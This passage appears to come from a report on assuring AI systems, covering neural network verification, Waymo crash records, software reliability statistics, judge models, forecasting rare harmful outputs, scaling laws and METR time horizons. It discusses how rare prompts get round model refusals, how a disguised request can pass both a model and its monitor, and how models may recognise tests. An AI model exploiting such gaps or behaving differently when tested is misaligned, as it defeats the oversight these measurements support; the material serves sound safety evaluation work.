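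Each ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 such units and about 13,000 weights. Each of the 300 units can be on or off, which gives 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues' program treats the problem as a set of linear equations and inequalities and puts off deciding whether a unit is on or off. It splits a problem into two cases only when it has to, and can often rule out a whole group of cases at once. They checked, for example, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, using less than eight hours of computing. Another property failed, and the program produced a specific situation in which the network gave the wrong advice. On a further property, the program ran out of time.

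These proofs are much stronger than a test and do not depend on any theory of why training works, so they show that someone can assure a neural network without answering the alchemy charge. But the researchers could write down what the network should do in terms of distances, angles and speeds because the designers had worked out the right advice beforehand. No one has a similar formula for separating dangerous chemistry requests from harmless ones. Size is also a problem because frontier models have at least a million times as many weights. The MLEAP researchers found that, except for systems with very few inputs, current methods can mostly verify only local properties, such as whether small changes to one picture alter the answer.

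If a network has few enough possible inputs, an even simpler approach is to check them all. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes running a network on every entry of the tables it was trained to reproduce and storing a correction wherever its output differs. The generalisation gap that EASA asks about is then zero for those inputs, because none are left untested. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* examined more generally how mathematical proof could contribute to the approval of neural networks.

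### The crash record of driverless cars

A driverless car meets too many situations to list, so the most persuasive evidence about it comes from the road. Waymo, the largest American operator to publish its mileage, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 or so expected of human drivers at the average rate. They were in roughly 180 crashes that caused any injury, 82 per cent fewer than the expected 1,020. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The improvement was smallest for rear-end collisions, which caused injuries only 48 per cent less often than expected and make up about half of the cars' injury crashes.

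The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since some districts are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. The group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars, so it is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo's cars have made these streets safer, but it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver.

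Waymo analysed its own record, which is a reason for caution, but it publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have described their method in a peer-reviewed journal. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. The figures leave out freeways, and the cities involved get no appreciable snow. There are still too few miles to compare deaths separately. The record also covers only Waymo's cars. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, points out that other companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

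For assurance, the most important feature of the record is that it combines results from many software versions. Waymo changed its software many times over those miles, and each version alone has driven too little for a reliable comparison. The record is therefore strong evidence that the company's way of developing and checking software has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the next version. Waymo takes much the same view. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process can be trusted.

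### When assurance has worked without full theory

These cases are a small, non-random sample, so they cannot prove what assurance requires. But they have enough in common to suggest five conditions under which people have been able to vouch for something they only partly understood.

**A fixed design.** Evidence about a drug remains useful because next year's tablet contains the same molecule. EASA applies the same principle to neural networks and does not currently accept one that keeps learning in service. To use a network approved for one airport at another, a company must revisit its data and repeat much of the work on generalisation, training and testing. A company that buys a ready-made model must analyse the functions it does not need and prepare to switch them off. That is reasonable for a model that detects runways, but any given user of a frontier model needs almost none of its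 functions, and developers have no dependable way of removing the rest.

A measured error rate means little until someone bounds the setting by specifying the mix of inputs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86 per cent on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7 per cent on the actual proportions in Germany. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) concludes that reliability generally depends on the users as well as the software, and builds a description of expected use into its calculations. Years of traffic records supply that description for a car in Phoenix. The developer of a frontier model can measure last month's use,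 but a new product or a newly popular way of getting round the model's refusals can make the description out of date.

One condition that has helped other fields is having many similar units to compare. Inspectors had thousands of boilers of similar construction, and each car in Waymo's fleet adds to the evidence about the others. Frontier models easily meet this condition, since millions of people use identical copies. But whereas a badly made boiler endangers the people near it, a weakness in a model is already present in every copy when someone discovers it.

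**Visible and survivable failures.** Engineers could learn from boiler explosions because nobody could overlook them and the damage, though terrible, was local. Similarly, when a Waymo car drove into a telephone pole in Phoenix in 2024, the company recalled the software on all 672 of its cars and changed how they judged such obstacles. Learning is much harder when the harm looks like ordinary illness, as it did with rofecoxib. Many failures of a frontier model are also hard to notice, because someone who gets bad advice about chest pain may never find out that it was bad, let alone tell the developer. Other failures might be visible but too severe for developers to wait and learn from, such as help with a weapon that kills thousands of people. Records of past use are the wrong evidence for those failures, because the safety case has to be sound before the first one occurs.

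Dong and colleagues observe that conventional assurance relies on standards that grew out of vast engineering experience, which systems with machine learning do not yet have. More than a century passed between Trevithick's engine and the American boiler code, and much of the experience behind that code came from fatal accidents. Drug regulators tightened their rules after thalidomide. Waymo needed less time and did much less harm, partly because it began with human drivers ready to take over and added cities gradually. A frontier developer can also release a model in stages, but if a model with new capabilities replaces it within months, much of what the developer has learned will be about a system no longer in use.

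## How much safety can testing alone establish?

A developer who is about to release a new model has no record of its use, only test results. Suppose the developer picks 10,000 requests at random from those that users will make, and the model handles every one safely. If the model fails on a fraction p of such requests, the chance of 10,000 clean results is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, and a higher failure rate would make the clean run more surprising still. In general, after n tests without a failure,

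95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ten thousand tests without a failure are consistent with 3 failures in 10,000 uses, or 300,000 in a billion. The "95 per cent" describes the rule, not the model. If a system's true failure rate is above some limit, it will pass all the tests needed to establish that limit at most one time in twenty. A single failure among the tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

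The rule requires no knowledge of how the system works, so it holds even for a neural network that nobody can explain. But it does require that the tests come from the same mix of requests as real use, that they are independent of one another, and that someone judges every result correctly.

### A thousand hours without a failure

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor can conclude when a program runs for a long time and never fails. They assumed that failures arrive at some constant average rate and that the assessor starts with no idea what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure,

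chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000 hours and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million.

Assessors usually know something about a program before they test it. The simplest version of the full formula accounts for this by replacing t₀ with b + t₀, where b acts as hours of clean running credited to the program before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who wants even odds of a million further hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. In that case b must be 999,000, so the assessor must believe almost the whole claim before testing. They wrote that beliefs this strong must have a scientific foundation. The engineer with the lift cable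 had one in metallurgy. The developer of a frontier model needs one too, and current theory does not provide it.

A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will be safe. If a company has succeeded all n times it has used a method, and nobody knows anything else about the method, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe models, that chance is nine in ten, and a one-in-ten chance of an unsafe model is far too high if the harm could be catastrophic. The formula also applies only if the ninth model resembles the first eight, and developers try to make each model more capable than the last.

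Testers can also repair each fault they find and continue testing. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose testing lasted through 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which makes the failure-free hours before the repair much weaker evidence of reliability. Retraining a model after a failed safety test carries this risk because it changes many weights at once, and nobody can tell from inspecting them what else has changed.

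### Why nobody can test a flight computer to the required standard

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take for aircraft. They took a required failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. Running one computer until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 computers running side by side, the first failure would take about 114 years. These are minimum times, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

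The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even a rate of 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour in one critical system would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

The authorities that certified software for civil airliners decided that no method could reliably estimate such small probabilities, so they asked for good development practice and set no numerical target. British nuclear guidelines never let an operator assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. A plant that needed more safety had to get it from a separate protection system.

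Extra safeguards help only to the extent that they fail on different occasions. If a model and its monitor each fail once in 10,000 times, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million times. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures were independent, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the others. Similarly, a cleverly disguised harmful request may get past both a language model and a monitor that is also a language model.

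### What if the tests are not independent?

A Bayesian calculation needs a starting belief about every possible failure rate, and few assessors could honestly supply one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Infinitely many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that would give the least support to the safety claim after the tests.

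Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the system passes 10,000 tests. The least favourable beliefs put 90 per cent of the probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10 per cent on a rate just above 1 in 10,000. A system with the lower rate would pass all the tests with probability 0.905, and one with the higher rate with probability 0.368. The confidence in the claim is therefore at least

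(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.957

After 50,000 tests without a failure, the guaranteed confidence is 99.9 per cent. But if the assessor could say beforehand only that the failure rate was 90 per cent likely to be at most 1 in 10,000, no number of failure-free tests would raise the guaranteed confidence above 90 per cent. In the worst case consistent with that belief, all the probability lies on rates just above and just below the limit, which tests cannot tell apart. Failure-free tests help an assessor who has some reason to think the failure rate is well below the claimed limit.

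Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied the method to doubts about whether test results are independent. If failures are independent, a system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 has only a 0.7 per cent chance of passing 50,000 tests in a row. If each failure instead has a 99 per cent chance of leading straight to another, then at the same overall failure rate a run of failures begins only about once in a million demands, and the system has a 95 per cent chance of passing all 50,000 tests. In the extreme case, where one failure always leads to another, it has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing any number of tests.

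Salako and Zhao then considered an assessor who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests are correlated in this way. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's guaranteed confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. Someone who assumed independence would approach certainty, which Salako and Zhao call "extremely optimistic". The guaranteed confidence falls because a very long clean run could mean that the system is excellent, that the tests are too easy, or that whoever checks the results is missing the failures, and more tests of the same kind cannot settle which. The result is a worst case and does not predict that real tests are correlated. An assessor can use it to decide when to stop counting tests and start examining them.

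With a language model, the problem is mainly how testers choose prompts. Each new conversation starts from the same weights, so one test does not affect the next. But testers often write a few requests and reword each one many times. Rewording 100 requests in 100 ways each produces 10,000 tests. If wording made no difference to the model, these would count as only 100, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

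### Fast copies and slow judges

A developer can make as many copies of a frontier model as the available computers can run. If 10,000 copies each run one test every ten seconds, they finish 3 billion tests in about 35 days, enough to support a failure rate of one in a billion. That is expensive but possible, and nobody could test a flight computer in a similar way. Butler and Finelli foresaw this exception. They calculated that a system which receives one input a month in use, but which testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the aircraft standard. They also warned that someone has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

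The slowest step in testing a language model is judging its answers. The last column below assumes that one person judges one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures the limit allows in a billion uses | Time for one person to judge the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 3 months |
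| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 | 25 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 | 25,000 years |

Developers therefore use other models as judges. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, the developer can compensate by running twice as many tests. But if the judge misses every failure of a certain kind, such as dangerous advice in a language it handles poorly, more tests will not reveal those failures. False alarms are also a problem, because a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would leave people with 3 million answers to read after 3 billion tests.

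The other difficulty is making the tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most pre-release tests cover too little, differ from what users do, and are easy for a model to recognise as tests. It proposes a method that OpenAI now uses. The developer takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each conversation and has the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the share after release, which the developer can check later. OpenAI reports that the method improved its estimates for several models in the GPT-5 series. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method was right 92 per cent of the time about whether error rates would rise or fall.

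For ordinary use, this is probably the best available answer to the complaint that tests are unrepresentative. Williams and colleagues say the developer's main remaining problems are simulating enough conversations and spotting bad behaviour in them, the two problems in the table. The method also leaves a gap, because people wrote the old conversations for an old model. A more capable model attracts new uses, and a user who gets a different reply will write something different next. Outsiders face a further obstacle, since companies can rarely share private conversations. OpenAI researchers have looked at whether WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, could replace them.

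### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request many times and then answer it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when asked each one 10,000 times. For the most cautious of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

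A tester who asks each question once and records a refusal doesn't learn how likely the model is to answer on another try. A question that gets an answer once in 1,000 tries is much more likely to cause trouble than one that gets an answer once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. They estimated the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of prompts.

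An invented example shows how. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and that 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. For prompts ten times as rare, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The forecast assumes that it will go on shrinking by a third:

| How rare the prompt is | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
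| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 470 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who had tried 1,000 prompts and seen only refusals would learn that the worst of a million prompts would probably succeed about once in every 15 attempts. This pattern is a straight line on a graph of −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest points.

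The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and in most of the experiments the researchers measured the probability of one particular sentence of instructions, which is quick to compute. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Over all their combinations of models and sample sizes, the forecast was that close 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time. A tenfold error is large by the standards of most engineering, but a forecast with that error is far better than no estimate.

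The straight line has a basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. The theory shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, and the line corresponds to one of them. So the forecast combines measurement with a modest amount of theory. The theory applies only if the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones and the highest test scores already follow the pattern that holds for more extreme scores. Jones and colleagues also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model. They checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, whereas a popular model may receive billions.

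Measuring a small failure rate by sampling directly takes many samples. Angell and colleagues found a method that reached a good estimate with 10 to 20 times fewer. They altered a model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 10 in the altered model and 1 in 100,000 in the original, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. With enough samples, the corrected average approaches the original model's failure rate. The method needs access to the weights, which a developer has, and it relies on a fallible AI judge. The researchers did not try it on models that reason at length before answering.

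They also used it to show how much wording matters. For each question, another model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings, without tricks. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading hatred of foreigners, but a 28 per cent chance when the question was reworded with practically the same meaning. The rate measured for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, although the researchers could use a large sample of phrasings to predict the worst case among the rest fairly well.

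*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines where the forecasts of Jones and colleagues go wrong. The most worrying errors arise when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion real prompts would contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts is largely unrelated to its behaviour on the rare ones, a better method of extrapolation will not help.

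On prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, the forecast probability that a reply begins with an offensive word was too low for all eleven openly available models tested. In one case, chosen because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low. With larger samples and a wider range of risk measures, the forecast was mostly too high. There is also a proof that a test set can match real use as closely as anyone likes on two standard measures of overall similarity, yet differ from it by any amount in the most extreme cases once the number of uses is large enough. A developer therefore cannot show that a test set is good enough for rare failures by showing that it resembles real traffic on average.

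Schwarzer and Niekum proposed training a model so that its behaviour in use is easier to forecast from tests. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test group and a large group representing real use, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the first group to the second. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The idea is attractive for assurance because engineers in other fields often choose a design partly because they can predict how it will fail. But when the researchers left out a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. They have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and training has to include the rare kinds of prompt that matter.

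### Right once and right every time

A test score can also mislead because most scores count single tries, while a safety claim may require consistent success. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

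Part of that drop is arithmetic. If its mistakes fall at random, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row only 61 per cent. But 73 per cent of the wrong answers concerned visual perception, so a user who relied on a model to read pictures would see more failures than the overall score suggests, and a user who gave it only text would see fewer.

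The figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose known weak spots. They built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The exam does show that the models usually have the ability they fail to use. The five best models each succeeded at least once in every family, and across all 18 models the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

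The relevant number depends on the claim. A hospital that wants a model to read every label correctly needs the consistent score. If the claim is that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, a low score on single tries is weak evidence, because a user can ask many times and needs only one good answer. For a claim that the model always refuses, the 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B is more informative than the 1.6 per cent.

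### Claims that testing can support by itself

A single confirmed failure refutes a claim that a model never does something, so testing can always show that a model is unsafe in some respect. Testing can also support a positive claim without theory when the tolerable failure rate is moderate, the model is fixed, the mix of requests is known and fairly steady, and a judge can recognise a failure. For example, a company could show that a model gives a plainly unsafe reply to fewer than one in 10,000 of the requests users sent last month. It could also show that a new model does no worse than the old one on the same conversations. A mediocre judge affects that comparison less, as long as it treats both models alike.

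Such claims are worth having because they cover a large part of what people use language models for, and a developer can renew them for each version by rerunning the tests. This is quicker than waiting for a track record like the one driverless cars have built up on the road.

Testing alone cannot show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Suppose people use a model a billion times a day, and society will tolerate at most one catastrophic failure in ten years. The failure rate then has to be below 1 in 3.65 trillion, and by the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 11 trillion tests without a failure. At a rate of 3 billion tests every 35 days, 10,000 copies of the model would need about 350 years. More computers could shorten that, but no judge comes close to the accuracy required, and nobody could show that the tests included the rare prompts that would cause a catastrophe.

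Deliberate attacks also invalidate the calculation, because they change the mix of requests. Someone who finds the one prompt in a hundred million that gets round a model's refusals can send it repeatedly or post it online for others to use.

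## Can scaling laws and capability trends support a safety claim?

Test results describe a model that already exists, but a developer has to decide whether to train a larger model, and which precautions to prepare for it, before there is anything to test. Researchers have found several regularities that help forecast the properties of such a model. If one of them were reliable enough, a safety case could use it to support claims about an untested model, much as a lift engineer relies on the known strength of steel.

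### Predicting a larger model's loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its size, data or computing power. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the most influential set in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the loss of a language model fell along a smooth curve while computing power grew more than a millionfold. Researchers now usually write the curve as

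loss = floor + A / C^α

where C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants fitted to the results of smaller models. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

Suppose a developer trains some small models and estimates that their loss has a floor of 1.7 nats. The loss is 2.7 with one unit of computing power and 2.5 with ten, so the part above the floor has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.8. Under a power law, that part shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in computing power. With 10,000 units, the part above the floor would be 0.8^4, or 0.41, so the forecast loss is 2.11. The developer can make this forecast before paying for a training run 1,000 times larger than any so far.

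An error in the floor also changes the forecast little. If the true floor were 1.5, a curve through the same two points would give 2.08 for the large model, only 0.03 lower. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a forecast of this kind, which accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But theorists still have no agreed explanation of why the curve has this shape.

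The constants in scaling laws have been less dependable than the shape of the curve. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, did better on most tests than an earlier 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same computing power. Other researchers later traced much of the disagreement to details such as how the 2020 team had counted parameters and tuned its small models.

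In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected Hoffmann and colleagues' numbers. They recovered the data from a graph in the Chinchilla paper and repeated one of its three analyses. Their estimate of the loss floor was 1.82 nats instead of 1.69, and another constant was five times larger. Margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the old formula gives a loss of about 1.94 and the new one about 1.97. The mistake hardly affects a forecast close to the data, but it would badly mislead anyone who took the floor to be a fact about language.

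More seriously, the formula predicts only loss, and no safety claim is about loss. OpenAI also forecast, with some success, how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But on a test called hindsight neglect, which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 did very well, so a forecast based on the earlier models would have been wrong even about the direction of change.

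### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. LaMDA, a Google model, did the same at about 10^23. This is a safety concern because a developer whose small models all fail at a dangerous task could not infer that the next model will fail too.

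Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. If a task takes k steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^k

A model that gets each step right with probability p has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting ten steps right in a row when p is 0.5, 11 per cent when p is 0.8, 35 per cent when p is 0.9 and 90 per cent when p is 0.99. If a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, steady progress on each step looks like a long failure followed by a leap. A small test makes the leap look sharper, because a success rate of 0.1 per cent will usually show up as zero on 100 questions. When the three researchers rescored the arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, GPT-3 improved smoothly with size.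 In a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

The two papers disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already reported that loss on tests with all-or-nothing scoring often improves while the score is still near zero. Such scoring is also sometimes the right choice. A nerve agent recipe with one wrong step may be useless, so the danger could rise as abruptly as the score. The work by Schaeffer and colleagues could still help a safety case, because a developer who measures performance on each step can see the rise coming. But the developer has to know what the steps are, and a capable model may find a different route.

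Later work supports both sides. Du and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against a model's loss instead of its size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and smoother scoring did not remove this threshold. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that giving small models extra training on a task makes the ability appear earlier, and that the size of this shift helps to predict when it will appear without the extra training. In the best cases, their predictions held for models with up to four times the computing power. This is useful, but the range is much shorter than the 10,000-fold range over which GPT-4's loss was forecast.

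Researchers have explained many sudden jumps in capability after the event, but they still can't say in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of loss for models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Nobody had forecast that figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to the graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

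### METR's time horizon

Another approach is to track abilities directly over time instead of loss. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, does this by comparing models with people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a person, so the time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes.

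As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If the curve has a slope of 1, a simple case, its formula is

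chance of success = h / (h + t)

where t is the human time for a task and h is the horizon. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At the other end, it would have a 1 per cent chance on a task of nearly 2,700 hours, more than a working year. METR has no tasks of that length, so nobody knows whether the curve keeps its shape so far out. But a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous concerns that end of the curve, because an attacker may need only one success.

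The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So more attempts would help an attacker only with some tasks.

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of a little under an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about seven hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures come from a new, harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a safety plan based on the seven-month trend would have underestimated horizons by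 a factor of nearly four within 20 months.

Kwa and colleagues had warned that growth might have sped up in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original trend as doubling every four months, which would have implied 32 hours, much closer to what happened. The same data therefore supported both a good forecast and a bad one, depending on how many years the forecaster used, and no theory was available to determine how many to use.

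Even specialists found the trend hard to use. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. Yet her forecast of 24 hours is not far from METR's November figure, although the tasks had changed by then.

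### How good is the ruler?

METR had to replace its tasks because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above about 16 hours. In an earlier revision, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated METR's analysis and allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is awkward for safety cases, because a claim that a model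 is below some dangerous level depends on the horizon itself, and a precise doubling time does little to support it.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how much harder tasks become for models as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily on either side of that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of progress at a given time may come from this unevenness.

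A program can check the answers to nearly all these tasks, so they also suit reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, though the newest models have become better at designing them over the past year.

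In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a stronger criticism by comparing extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' work, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for matching models and 41 times longer than Google's. Results also varied greatly between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex tasks that involved writing the code that runs the company's models.

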